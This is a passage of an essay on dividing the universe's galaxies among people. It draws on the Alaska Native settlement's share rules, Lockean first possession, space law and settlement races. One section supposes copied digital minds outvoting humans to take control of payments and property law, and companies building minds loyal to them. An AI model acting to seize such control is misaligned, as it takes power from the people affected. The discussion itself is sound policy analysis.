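Kwa estimates that someone would need to invest between $250 and $25,000 today to buy a galaxy at the auction. If investments had grown a thousandfold by then, a galaxy at the upper limit would cost $25 million. Someone who had invested today's average wealth, about $60,000, could buy 2.4 galaxies at that price, which is an equal share. But this works only for people whose investments keep pace with the world economy. AI could make a few assets enormously valuable and leave others, including most people's skills, worth very little.

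The upper limit makes most sense if a government sells all the galaxies at once, because buyers can't pay more than they have. It is less convincing if everybody receives galaxies for free and only some people sell. If a tenth of the galaxies came up for sale, buyers could pay ten times as much for each, or $250,000, before they ran out of money. They would never spend everything they owned, but the price still depends on how many people are willing to sell as well as on how rich the buyers are.

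Kwa bases the lower limit on political risk. If a small group bought the universe for less than 1% of the world's assets, whoever held power a thousand years later might call the sale unfair and cancel it, or shoot down the owners' probes. Buyers who expected this would offer even less.

Boycko and colleagues warned that governments would be tempted to take back companies that a few wealthy people had bought cheaply. In 2003 the Russian authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of Yukos, and a state oil company soon owned Yukos's most valuable oilfields. The citizens who had once held vouchers got none of the oilfields back. Similarly, if new rulers cancelled a sale of galaxies, they could easily keep the galaxies instead of returning them to the people who had sold them.

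### Would enough people sell to matter?

The reader of *AI 2040* who expected few people to sell their galaxies thought the plan would flood the market, leaving buyers without enough money to tempt most owners. If so, a ban on sales would be unnecessary.

Today's distribution of wealth suggests otherwise. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimates that the poorest half of the world owns about 2% of all wealth and the richest tenth about 76%. On Kwa's total, each person in the poorest half has around $2,400. If the richest tenth offered $5 trillion for all of the poorest half's galaxies, each seller would get about $1,200, half of what they already own. The buyers would spend 1.3% of their wealth and get ten billion galaxies, half of all those within reach.

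Not everyone would accept, and competition between buyers might push the price up. If the buyers spent a tenth of their wealth instead, each seller would get about $9,000. That would be a much better deal for the poor, but even more of them would want to sell. A flooded market keeps prices low, but it doesn't stop people from selling if they urgently need the money and have no plans for a distant galaxy.

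The reader's prediction is more plausible if nobody is poor by the time sales begin, so the most important factor is whether the citizen's dividend starts before then. At the 2035 rate that Astral Codex Ten gives, the dividend would pay a person $1,200 in less than seven hours. Buyers would be richer too and could offer more, but few people would have to sell to pay for medicine or rent.

### Ways to limit sales

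The AI Futures Project has suggested a waiting period before people may sell, although it considers even this somewhat paternalistic. A delay would give people time to start receiving the dividend and to learn what galaxies are worth. Russia did nearly the opposite by giving people less than two years to use their vouchers. In 1971, by contrast, the US Congress barred Alaska Natives from selling shares in their new corporations for 20 years. Even a century's wait would put hardly any galaxies out of reach.

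Buyers would try to get round a delay by paying people now for a promise to hand over their galaxies later. Courts could refuse to enforce such promises, but some sales would still go ahead at terrible prices, as Boycko and colleagues would expect. A delay also doesn't help people who are no better at judging offers by the time it ends. In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen warns that an advanced AI could surely find a legally binding way to get humans to sign away everything they own. Sellers would need advisers as capable as the buyer's, even after twenty more years of experience.

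A full ban deals with that danger most directly, if it also covers disguised sales. An owner might keep the title to a galaxy but sign a contract letting a company run it forever and keep all the proceeds. The AI enforcers that Forethought discusses could prevent a probe from taking somebody else's star, but they couldn't easily tell a fair management contract from a hidden sale. The ban would have to limit what managers could keep and let owners dismiss them, at least where a message could arrive in time. It would also have to restrict gifts, because a buyer could secretly pay for one. That would prevent people from giving a galaxy to charity, which is one of the better things they might do with it.

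Leases work well for sunlight. Someone could rent out their part of the Sun's output for ten years and get it back undiminished, because using the light doesn't dim the Sun. But a tenant who leased the matter in a galaxy could use up the hydrogen and leave the owner with little of value. Distant galaxies also take millions or billions of years to reach, so a short lease on one would be useless, and a lease long enough to be useful would be practically a sale. A leases-only rule therefore makes sense for the solar system and perhaps the nearest stars.

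A minimum holding would let people sell part of their share but not all of it, so nobody would end up with nothing. In the example with 500 galaxies each, suppose the law required everyone to keep at least a tenth of their share. The satiable holder could sell 450 and still be 98% satisfied with the remaining 50, while the linear holder would have 950 and be 95% satisfied. The linear holder would get nine tenths of what they could gain from buying everything.

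The minimum would best come from nearby resources. An equal share of the Milky Way is 12 to 48 stars, enough for almost any satiable want, and the Milky Way is only about one 20-billionth of what there is to trade. Nearby resources also give their owner more immediate power over other people. A person who bought most of the Sun's output could dominate everyone on Earth, but owning a billion galaxies on the edge of the reachable universe would give them no such power for billions of years.

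The best combination seems to be to ban people permanently from selling that minimum, while letting them lease out sunlight, and to make them wait a long time before selling anything else. This wouldn't satisfy the critic on LessWrong, because people who sold their distant galaxies would still have far less energy, and so perhaps far shorter lives, than those who bought them. But the sellers would have made that choice when they were neither poor nor in a hurry. Their children would have had no say, and a couple with four children could leave each of them only half of one parent's minimum, unless the law also gave something to people born after the division.

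## Shares for those alive on one date: the Alaska Native settlement of 1971

On 18 December 1971, President Nixon signed the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act. It gave Alaska Natives who were alive that day shares in new corporations that would own land and money on their behalf. Those born later, whom Alaskans call "afterborns", got no shares of their own, and shareholders have argued ever since about whether to give them some.

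### The settlement

Oil companies found oil on Alaska's North Slope in the late 1960s and wanted to pipe it across the state to an ice-free port. Native peoples had unsettled claims to the land, so Congress needed a deal with them first. According to Fitzpatrick's *Alaska Native Lands and the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (ANCSA)* (2021), Native peoples gave up claims to more than 360 million acres. In return they received about 44 million acres and almost $1 billion.

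*Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), from the US government's audit office, the GAO, counts about 79,000 original shareholders, so the settlement came to roughly 550 acres and $12,000 per person. Most of it went to twelve regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations rather than to individuals. Each person got 100 shares in a regional corporation, and people enrolled in a village usually got another 100 in its village corporation. Among the people it included, the Act was as egalitarian as the *AI 2040* plan.

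To qualify for shares, a person generally needed at least one-quarter Native ancestry and had to apply before a deadline. Many people missed it, as Blair explains in *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations* (2016). Some were serving in Vietnam, many spoke little or no English, and about half of Alaska's village communities had no satisfactory telecommunications in 1970. In 1988 Congress allowed the corporations to admit them as shareholders. A worldwide roll would leave out far more people, because about 850 million have no official proof of identity, according to a World Bank estimate.

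The 20-year ban on selling shares was due to end in 1991. As that date approached, a Senate committee worried that many shareholders still lacked the business experience to sell without risking the loss of Native ownership. In 1988 Congress extended the ban until each corporation's shareholders voted to lift it, and by 2016 none had.

The ban on selling shares has prevented anything like the buying-up of Russian industry, but it has drawbacks. Six of the regional corporations reported net assets of between $83 and nearly $1,000 a share. Some shareholders told GAO that these figures meant little to them because they couldn't sell. They also can't punish bad managers by selling their shares. Still, a ban that shareholders can end by majority vote seems a good model for galaxies. It is much less paternalistic than a permanent ban, although anyone who wants to sell must first persuade a majority.

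### Letting the afterborns in

Under the original Act, Alaska Natives born after the cutoff date could get shares only from a relative. Anchorage Daily News' *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes Gatten, a man in Utqiagvik, a North Slope town where several generations often crowd into one home. The village corporation owns a great deal of empty land nearby. Gatten had inherited ten shares from his mother, too few to qualify for one of the corporation's land programmes. He had also inherited two lots with no road access, but when he tried to swap one, the only lots available were next to the sewage lagoon.

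Amendments in 1988 and 1992 let corporations issue up to 100 new shares to each afterborn. Existing shareholders must approve this by a majority of the shares voted at a meeting. The table shows the regional corporations whose shareholders have approved new shares for afterborns, using GAO's membership figures.

| Corporation | Opened to afterborns | Shareholders in 1982 | Shareholders in 2011–12 |
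| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arctic Slope | By 1990 | 3,738 | 11,090 |
| NANA | By 1992 | 4,828 | 12,923 |
| Doyon | By 1992 | 9,061 | 18,536 |
| Sealaska | 2007 | 15,787 | 21,263 |
| Ahtna | By 2008 | 1,074 | 1,751 |
| Calista | 2015 | 13,306 | 12,602 |
| Bering Straits | 2025 | 6,333 | 6,455 |
| Bristol Bay | 2025 | 5,401 | 8,660 |

According to Alaska Business' *A Tradition*, nine of the twelve regional corporations have now issued shares to descendants. Village corporations have been slower. At the end of 2021, only about a dozen of the 200 or so regional and village corporations had done so.

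Support for opening the roll at Bristol Bay Native Corporation rose from 27% in 1984 to 47% in 1994, 69% in 2014 and 72% in 2024, according to the corporation's polls (Bristol Bay Native Corporation, 2024). In 2014, half of those asked said their support depended on protecting benefits such as dividends. The vote in October 2025 was about 86% in favour (KDLG, *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants*, 2025).

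The electorate had changed too. By 2024, about 60% of Bristol Bay's shareholders had received their shares as gifts or inheritances, and many probably had siblings or cousins with none. A closed group can therefore vote to admit others, but it may take half a century, and it helps if some of those first excluded have already been given or inherited shares. People with no relatives on the roll can't count on being admitted. Even some relatives were excluded at Sealaska, which at first admitted only descendants with at least one-quarter Native ancestry. Its shareholders dropped this condition in 2022 by 57% to 40%, according to the Juneau Empire's *Sealaska Corp drops blood quantum requirement*. That made about 15,000 more people eligible.

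### What the newcomers cost

New shares dilute the old ones. In 2010, Arctic Slope paid a dividend of $64.26 a share, or $73.7 million in all, which implies about 1.15 million shares. If it had kept its roll closed, it would have had only about 374,000 shares, and the same money would have paid $197 a share.

Opening the roll mostly moved money from small families to large ones. A childless shareholder would have received $6,400 instead of $19,700, a loss of about two thirds. A family with one original shareholder and two enrolled children would have received about $19,300 from its 300 shares, compared with $19,700 from 100 shares under a closed roll.

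Arctic Slope still paid the highest dividend of any regional corporation that year, helped by its oil business. Bering Straits, which had kept its roll closed, paid $2.35 a share. Profits clearly mattered more than the number of shareholders. But dilution continues as long as the roll stays open. NANA (2026) announced a distribution of $8.15 a share this spring, on roughly 2 million shares. Divided among the 1.55 million shares it appears to have had in 2010, the same total would have been $10.66 a share.

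The latest corporations to open enrollment have tried to limit the dilution of existing shares by giving newcomers fewer shares. Bristol Bay is offering 20 shares each, and about 12,000 people may qualify. If all of them enrolled and total dividends stayed the same, the payment on each old share would fall by about 30%. With 100 shares each, it would fall by almost 70%. Bering Straits Native Corporation chose 50 shares, and its *Shareholder Resolution* (2025) predicts that the number of shareholders will triple within five years. Existing shareholders voted overwhelmingly for the change, even though descendants would hold about 57% of the stock if that prediction is right.

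Descendants may also miss out on some payments. Sealaska distributed $29.7 million this April, of which $23.1 million was natural-resource revenue reserved for two older classes of stock (Sealaska 2026). Newly enrolled descendants hold a different class.

Bristol Bay hopes to keep raising dividends for existing shareholders even as it admits new ones. A successful business may manage that because its profits can grow along with its membership, but the number of reachable galaxies can't grow. Every galaxy given to a newcomer therefore leaves one fewer for everyone else.

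### Groups that multiply

Suppose two groups of 100 people divide the universe equally. One group doubles every 25 years and the other stays the same size. After a century, the first group has 1,600 people and the second has 100. An open roll would redivide the universe equally among all 1,700 people, while a snapshot would leave each group with its original half.

| After 100 years | Open roll | Snapshot |
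| --- | --- | --- |
| Growing group's total | 94% | 50% |
| Stable group's total | 6% | 50% |
| Each person in the growing group | 0.059% | 0.031% |
| Each person in the stable group | 0.059% | 0.5% |

Everyone began with 0.5%. Under the open roll, the stable group loses nearly nine tenths of its holdings because other people chose to have children. It could have more children to keep up, but that would only make everybody's share smaller. Under the snapshot, each person in the growing group ends up with a sixteenth of the original share, while each person in the stable group still has a full one. The growing group's members can fairly complain that they didn't choose to have so many relatives.

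The Alaska settlement fixes how shared revenue is divided between regions but lets each regional corporation admit new members. The corporations pool 70% of their revenue from timber and minerals and divide it in proportion to each region's original enrolment. Each corporation can admit as many descendants as its shareholders will accept, but this doesn't increase its share of the pool, so its existing shareholders bear most of the dilution. Arctic Slope, for example, tripled its membership without becoming entitled to a larger share.

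The same arrangement would protect the stable group in the example, because a group that chose to grow faster would reduce only its own members' shares. The shares of the growing group's children would still shrink, and the boundaries between groups would become very important.

### Minds that can copy themselves

The growing group needed a century to multiply by sixteen, but a digital mind, meaning an AI with experiences and desires of its own, might do it in under an hour. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software is easy to copy wherever there is hardware to run it. If each copy took ten minutes to make and then began copying itself, the copies of a single mind would outnumber humanity after 33 doublings, or five and a half hours. A shortage of hardware would slow this growth, but digital minds could still become a majority well within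 a human lifetime.

An open roll couldn't last once digital minds can be copied. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income that pays every mind the same amount. As copies multiplied, the payment would soon have to fall below what a human needs to live, towards the much smaller sum that keeps a digital mind running. If a government instead spent the money wherever it bought the most life, it might choose a year for a digital mind over a day for a human. Under majority rule, the copies could vote to take control of the payments and of property law.

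The LessWrong critic would count a person and all their clones as one holder. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar for elections, where people would share their vote with any duplicates they make. This is sensible on the day the copies are made, when they have the same memories and want the same things. After a thousand years of separate lives, they could be as different as two strangers. A company could also avoid the rule by making each new mind slightly different. Officials would then have to decide how much two minds may differ before they count as two.

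A simpler rule would make whoever creates a mind provide for it. A person who makes a copy, or a company that designs a new mind from scratch, would give it part of their own share. There would be no need to measure how alike the minds were, and nobody could enlarge their total share by making more of them.

Shulman and Bostrom test such rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans in the same position. If people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would surely set quotas or require parents to deposit enough money to support each child. If those limits are fair for humans, they are also fair for minds that can reproduce that fast.

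This deals with claims based on numbers, but not with claims from individuals who could benefit far more than a human from the same galaxy. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the two and objects that the paper it responds to conflates them. The distinction matters here because equal shares don't depend on how much anyone benefits, so neither a very happy AI's extra enjoyment nor a human's expensive ambitions would justify a larger share.

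Whether AIs should have shares at all is a harder question. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the principles that a mind's moral status should not depend on what it is made of or how it came into existence, both of which favour including AIs. Anyone who wants to exclude all AIs must explain why this differs from excluding people by race. But whoever builds a mind can choose what it wants. A company could create a billion conscious, contented minds whose greatest wish was for the company to prosper. If those minds received shares, the company would effectively control their galaxies.

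Universal rights could protect AIs from torture without giving each of them a galaxy, but it would be hard to justify permanently denying property to beings with the same moral status as humans. A separate, fixed pool for AIs would avoid both problems, much as Alaska's formula protects one region from growth in another. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to either side with a split of 99.99% for digital minds and 0.01% for humans. The human share would still be two million galaxies, or at least 12 million stars per person on Ord's lower estimate. Humans with satiable preferences would lose almost nothing under this split, but those with linear preferences would lose nearly everything. Many people would therefore demand a much larger human pool. Any split would need to be settled before AIs began to be copied.

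### Providing for people who come later

Inheritance is the simplest way to provide for afterborns. Gifts and bequests spread Bristol Bay's original shares from about 5,500 people to 12,000 without the corporation issuing new stock. But how much each person receives depends on family size. An only child whose parents each had 100 shares could inherit 200, while five children of a single shareholder would get 20 each. And if advanced medicine let the first holders live for millions of years, their descendants would have to rely on gifts.

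Long lives would also undermine the method most Alaskan corporations use for newcomers. They issue life-estate shares, which return to the corporation when the holder dies and can then be reissued. This limits dilution and stops families from accumulating votes, but the shares never return if the holder doesn't die. Shares in sunlight could instead last for a fixed term, but that wouldn't work for a galaxy that takes a billion years to reach.

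Requiring parents to endow their children would be more likely to work. Suppose a person starts with 12 stars as bright as the Sun and their descendants double in number every 25 years. After 30 doublings, or 750 years, each descendant would still have about 200,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses today. Minds that copied themselves every ten minutes would double 30 times in five hours, but they would divide only the original's share. If the law barred people from selling some minimum share, it would still have to let parents give part of it to their children.

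Some children would still have parents who had lost or wasted everything, which is a reason to keep a reserve as well. The Kuskokwim Corporation in Alaska created 200,000 shares, enough for 2,000 afterborns, and let its shareholders decide later whether to issue more. Suppose the two groups in the example set aside half the universe and divided it equally among everyone alive after a century. The growing group would have 72% of the total, and each person in the stable group would have about six times as much as each person in the growing one, instead of sixteen times.

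Staged release holds resources in reserve and hands them out on a timetable. One version releases a tenth at a time, with each date ten times further off than the last. Eight tenths would be released within 100 million years, with very little lost to the expansion of space. The ninth share would wait a billion years and lose about a fifth of its galaxies, and the tenth would lose far more. Opening the 1,000-light-year shells one at a time would be slower still. The first shell contains roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people, and there are 16.5 million shells between here and the edge of the affectable universe. At one a century, the last would open after 1.65 billion years. It would be much better to finish within a million years, before much had moved out of reach.

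Each release would also need its own headcount. If every round were divided equally among everyone alive at the time, a fast-growing group would get a larger share each time, so staged release still requires a choice between open and closed rolls.

People would also have to trust the timetable. The 1971 Act assured shareholders that they could sell for fair value from 1991, according to a White House file in the Reagan Library, but Congress changed the terms three years before that date. Many shareholders welcomed the change, but people waiting for the last nine tenths of the universe might fare worse, because whoever is in power a century from now could keep it.

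### Choosing the date

Alaska's date was hard to exploit because it was the day the President signed the Act, and nobody could have planned a birth around that. It was still arbitrary, since a baby born that day could get 100 shares and one born the next day got none. Compiling the rolls took several years, but if someone alive on the date died in the meantime, their shares went to their heirs.

In a worldwide division, moving the date one day later would add about 360,000 newborns and remove about 170,000 people who had died. Moving it decades later would change which parts of the world got the most. Africa has about 19% of the world's people today and will have about 37% in 2100, according to the United Nations' 2024 projections. African governments would therefore have good reason to oppose basing shares on today's population, which countries with shrinking populations would have good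 reason to favor.

Announcing the date in advance would encourage people to create more shareholders before it arrived. If a galaxy sold for $25,000, a baby born by then would receive about $60,000 worth of galaxies, which could easily influence a poor couple's plans to have children. AI companies could respond much faster by filling their data centres with new minds the night before.

The best cutoff date for people is probably the day the rule is announced, because that leaves no time to have children in order to claim more shares. If digital minds were also eligible, they would need an earlier date, before companies had any reason to expect a division and create more minds to claim shares. Enrolment could stay open indefinitely for anyone who was alive on the cutoff date but missed the count. More than half a century after the Alaskan settlement, the Bering Straits Native Corporation still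 expects to find up to 30 such people.

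## First possession: Locke's theory and the law of space mining

Under first possession, whoever first takes or works an unowned thing owns it. Unlike equal division, this rule doesn't require anyone to compile a list of claimants. People have long acquired fish and wild berries this way, and several countries now apply the same rule to ore from asteroids. If it also applied to galaxies, it would give almost everything to whoever owned the fastest probes.

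### Locke's argument

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic argument for the rule in the *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke starts from the premise that God gave the world to everyone in common. Nobody can eat an apple without keeping it from everyone else, so there must be some way for people to make parts of the world their own. This can't require everyone's consent, because people would starve waiting for it.

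Locke next argues that people own their bodies, so they also own their labour. Someone who gathers acorns under an oak mixes their labour with the acorns, and nobody else can take the acorns without taking the labour too. Likewise, a farmer owns as much land as they till, plant and can use the product of.

In Locke's theory, a person can acquire property through someone else's labour. Locke counts the turf a servant cuts as the employer's property, and by the same reasoning, ore that a robot digs belongs to the robot's owner. But a servant has agreed to work for wages. If the robot were a digital mind that owned itself and had made no such agreement, the argument would seem to give the ore to the robot.

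Locke sets two limits on what people may take. First, they may take only what they can use before it spoils. If the grass in a farmer's enclosure rots on the ground, the land still counts as waste, and someone else may take it. Second, they must leave "enough, and as good" for others, which is the original form of the proviso. A man who drinks from a river harms nobody, because there is still plenty of water for everyone else.

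Money weakens the first limit. Gold doesn't rot, so a farmer can work a huge estate, sell the surplus and keep the gold. Locke thought people had tacitly agreed to unequal holdings by agreeing to use money. This is the weakest step in the argument, because someone who needs coins to buy bread has hardly agreed to the size of their neighbour's estate.

### Nozick's weaker proviso

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), doubted that mixing labour with things could settle who owns them. He asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just wastes the juice, and whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He still defended first possession, but with a different version of Locke's proviso.

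Read strictly, Locke's original proviso seems to rule out private ownership of anything finite. Suppose people take galaxies one by one until none is left. The first person to find none can complain about whoever took the last one. But whoever took the second-to-last galaxy left only one, which nobody could take without wronging someone, so they had not left enough either. The same argument applies to each earlier taker, back to the first.

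Nozick avoided this problem by setting a weaker condition. Taking something must not leave other people worse off overall than if it had stayed unowned and open to use. They may lose the chance to own it, as long as jobs, trade and cheaper goods make up for the loss. This baseline is very low, because people would be poor in a world where nobody could own resources. The condition therefore matters only in unusual cases. For example, if every other waterhole in a desert dries up, the owner of the last one can't charge whatever they like.

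G. A. Cohen objected in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that Nozick compares private ownership only with a world without owners, though other comparisons are possible. Suppose two companies each dig 10 tonnes of metal a year from an unowned asteroid. One claims the whole asteroid, reorganises the work, raises total output to 100 tonnes and pays the other 11. Nozick's condition allows this because 11 is more than 10. But if the other company could have organised the work just as well, it would have had 89 tonnes by claiming first. The two could also have split the output equally, with 50 tonnes each. Because Nozick's condition doesn't take these alternatives into account, the company that claims first can keep nearly all the gain.

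Otsuka's stricter condition, that each taker must leave everyone else an equally good share, avoids both problems. If everyone takes only one share, no claimant finds everything already taken, at least as long as no new claimants are added.

### One asteroid and one galaxy

Suppose a probe lands on an asteroid a kilometre across and digs out 1,000 tonnes of metal. On Locke's theory, the probe's owner gets the metal and perhaps the pit, but not the untouched rock on the far side. The solar system has roughly a million other asteroids at least that big, so mining this one leaves enough and as good for others. It also satisfies Nozick's condition, since nobody on Earth was using the asteroid.

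Some sites are much scarcer, such as the few ridges near the Moon's poles that get sunlight for most of the year and lie close to craters that hold ice. The first company to cover one of these ridges with solar panels might leave nothing as good for the next. Locke's proviso would rule out an exclusive claim there, but Nozick's probably wouldn't unless other people had come to depend on the ridge.

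Suppose a fleet reaches a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and its owner claims them all when the first probe lands. That probe has worked only one rock beside one star, so Locke's theory leaves the other stars open to anyone. But if the probes copy themselves, they might work every star within a few million years, before any rival arrives. Locke expected holdings to stay small because no one person's labour could subdue very much, and self-copying probes remove that limit.

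Under the rule against waste, an owner would also have to use a star soon to keep it, because an unused star pours its energy into empty space, much as fruit rots in a neglected orchard. But Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, notes that most of the value of the universe's resources may come from using them in the very far future, and that using them too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰. Requiring early use might therefore waste far more than it saved. It would be better to treat stored hydrogen as Locke treats gold, so that owners who took their stars apart and saved the fuel could keep it.

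The two provisos differ most over how many galaxies one owner may have. An equal share is about 2.4 galaxies, so anyone could take two and leave two for each other person, but three would be too many. For a fixed population, Locke's "enough, and as good" therefore comes close to equal division. Nozick's version would let one company take every galaxy, as in Otsuka's example, and nearly all of the Sun's output, as long as it didn't shade the Earth.

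### What the law allows

The main treaty on space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which has 118 parties. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) point out that the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies largely wrote it, while developing countries and Indigenous nations had no say. Article I lets all states explore and use space freely. Article II bars "national appropriation" of space or celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". A country therefore can't acquire a crater by planting a flag there or working the ground.

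Lawyers disagree about whether a company may own what it mines in space. On the permissive reading, Article II covers only territory, and taking a tonne of ice from the Moon doesn't extend any country's borders. Similarly, no country can own the high seas, but a trawler owns its catch, an example Locke also used. Martinez and Johnson (2026) support part of this reading in *Is space a Global Common?*, arguing that Article II makes annexation legally impossible without making space the common property of humanity. The treaty applies the phrase "the province of all mankind" to the exploration and use of space, not to space itself.

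On the restrictive reading, "any other means" includes mining, because a miner uses a celestial body and comes to own part of it. The treaty also makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. A government can't give a company rights that the government itself doesn't have, so a law that lets citizens own asteroid ore amounts to national appropriation.

Recent practice favours the permissive reading. A US law of 2015 lets American citizens possess, use and sell the non-living resources they extract in space, although it disclaims any American sovereignty over celestial bodies. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, which covers companies based there if the government authorises their missions. The United Arab Emirates and Japan followed.

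More than fifty countries have also signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States and seven partners launched in 2020. Signatories agree that extracting resources isn't inherently national appropriation. The Accords provide for safety zones, where other operators should coordinate with whoever is already at work. A safety zone around the only good ice deposit in an area could have much the same effect as a territorial claim, even though it isn't one.

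The Moon Agreement of 1979 instead makes the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". It commits its parties to set up an international system to govern mining when it is about to become feasible, like the one countries have set up for the deep seabed. It bars anyone from owning resources "in place", which arguably allows ownership after extraction. Martinez and Johnson count only 17 parties since Saudi Arabia left in 2024, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

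Locke would have recognised this kind of agreement. In England, people had agreed by law to keep some land common, and nobody could fence it without the other commoners' consent. But such an agreement binds only those who make it. The Moon Agreement also covers only the solar system, so it would leave other stars unregulated even if every country joined.

A working group of the UN's space committee has been developing principles for space resources under a plan that runs from 2022 to 2027. The committee works by consensus, so any major space power can block a text, and the principles wouldn't be binding even if adopted.

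The permissive reading seems right for a few tonnes of ice, but on a large scale, owning the material amounts to owning the territory. A company that ground up an entire asteroid would own all of it without claiming any land. Likewise, someone whose machines took apart every star in a galaxy would own the galaxy. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, suggests working towards an international understanding of how the treaty deals with such de facto grabs. This seems more important than settling who owns small amounts of mined material.

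### Why speed pays

Someone who arrives second gets nothing under first possession, even if they are only a day late. Rivals therefore have a reason to spend resources on arriving sooner, even if doing so produces nothing else of value. At noon on 22 April 1889, the US government opened almost two million acres in Oklahoma to settlers, and tens of thousands of people raced for the best plots, though the land would have been just as fertile a week later. Some, later known as Sooners, had sneaked in early and hidden.

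The economist Gordon Tullock modelled this kind of contest in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If they spend *x* and *y*, the first can expect a profit of 100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*, which is highest when 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. Since the companies are identical, both spend 25, so together they spend half the value of the prize. With ten companies, each spends 9, and a tenth of the value is left.

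How many resources the race consumes also depends on what counts as possession. Locke thought that a hunter chasing a hare had already begun to own it. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a New York court took the opposite view and awarded a fox to the man who killed it, not the man whose hounds were chasing it. If launching a probe were enough to claim a galaxy, nobody would gain by overtaking it, but people could claim billions of galaxies with cheap probes that might never arrive. If only landing counts, a faster probe can always overtake an earlier one and claim the galaxy first.

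### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what might happen if such a race went on for a very long time. In his model, ships land at a star, build up industry and launch more ships. Nobody enforces property rights, so each star goes to whoever gets there first.

As a simplified example of the model, suppose a new colony has enough resources for one ship, and its resources double every ten years. Ships travel at half the speed of light to stars 50 light years away, and one in 32 survives the trip. A patient colony that builds for 100 years can launch 1,024 ships and found 32 new colonies. A hasty one that builds for 50 years can launch only 32 ships and found one colony. But the hasty settlers advance 50 light years every 150 years, while the patient ones take 200. After 6,000 years, the hasty settlers are 2,000 light years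 from home and the patient ones only 1,500, so the hasty settlers own the entire frontier. Settlers who built for less than 50 years would die out, because on average less than one of each colony's ships would survive.

Hanson's first result is that, at the leading edge, only one of the ships each colony launches survives to found another. If more survived, some settlers could give up the surplus to travel faster and pull ahead. Settlers would also devote much of their resources to protecting their ships, because if every light year is equally dangerous, a million ships twice as tough are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

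This future could come about even if the settlers didn't want it. People who stop to build a lasting civilisation fall behind, leaving the frontier to those who care mainly about staying in front. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns up the kindling but leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Resources that take a long time to exploit, perhaps including most starlight, would survive the first wave.

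Hanson's model assumes that settlers have varied values and act independently, and that the race lasts long enough for the fastest to take over the frontier. It also leaves out most of what slower settlers might later do with what remained. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The model therefore forecasts what could happen without enforceable rules, and people could still prevent that outcome by agreeing on such rules before the ships leave.

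### How large would the waste be?

Sandberg doubts that settlers would use up many resources. Probes could fly directly from the solar system to distant galaxies, so there would be few generations in which the fastest could displace everyone else. Going fast would also take few resources compared with what settlers would gain. If engineers could turn matter entirely into energy, one solar system could supply thousands of tonnes of probes, travelling at 96% of the speed of light, for every star in the reachable universe. Beyond some speed, dust and radiation would make going faster pointless.

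People with better aims could also race first and build their civilisation later. Instructions for what to do with a galaxy weigh almost nothing, so they would barely slow a probe. The builders would have to make sure the probes still followed those instructions billions of years later, but computers can correct copying errors far better than genes can.

A group can also reach distant resources sooner by launching later. On a journey of a billion light years at close to the speed of light, a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the probe just 30 centimetres a second faster. Gathering nearby resources first can also shorten the total time. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of the solar system's resources sends a probe 200 light years in 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years to fly there directly, but it can arrive in 214 if it first gathers material from nearby stars.

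The main exception comes when all the racers reach the maximum safe speed. They can then improve their chances only by sending more probes. Each probe is another chance to win, and they could put almost any amount of resources into launching them. Forethought also says it is very unclear how much would be wasted, because nobody knows how quickly settlers could harvest a star's energy to launch more probes. Its proposed AI enforcers could stop any probe that broke an agreed limit on racing.

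But a race that wastes little can still be very unfair. In Sandberg's simplest case, the richer group sends a slightly faster probe to every target and takes everything. If the poorer group foresees this, it has no reason to compete, so almost nothing is wasted. A group that starts with 51% of the resources could end up with every galaxy. A race between evenly matched rivals would waste more, but they might divide the universe between them, so that race is probably better for people who care about who owns the galaxies.

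### A lead that lasts

The richer group may owe its advantage to an earlier race in the solar system. Whoever first builds factories in space can use the material they reach to build more factories. Suppose two rivals have identical factories that double in number at the same rate, but one rival starts a year earlier. The table shows how much of the solar system's material the leader would have by the time none was left to take.

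| Time for factories to double | Doublings in a one-year lead | Leader's final share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 1 | 67% |
| Three months | 4 | 94% |
| One month | 12 | 99.98% |

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates that physical capital might double in about a year soon after AGI and suggests it could eventually double in weeks. It adds that if countries started together, one with 60% of the world's output might get only 60% of the new resources, rather than all of them.

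Even that could make a temporary advantage permanent. Suppose a country produces 90% of the world's output because its technology is a few years ahead. On Earth, other countries would eventually copy the technology and catch up. But if the leader had claimed 90% of the solar system in the meantime, the other countries together would have equally good machines but only a ninth as much material and energy.

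Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* (2026) lists other, more practical reasons to expect a lasting lead: scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from experience, and material that companies no longer have to launch from Earth. AFPC's *Strategic Implications of Lunar Mass Drivers as a Dual-Use Technology* (2026) warns about mass drivers, tracks on the Moon that could launch huge amounts of material into space. A rival that built the first one could control transport and influence who reached important places.

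The advantage isn't certain, though. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas, in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, complain that military planners often assume one without defining "first mover". Followers can copy the leader's designs, avoid its mistakes, and fight back by jamming signals, hacking or attacking launch sites. The leader may well stay ahead, but probably not if it has to fight everyone else.

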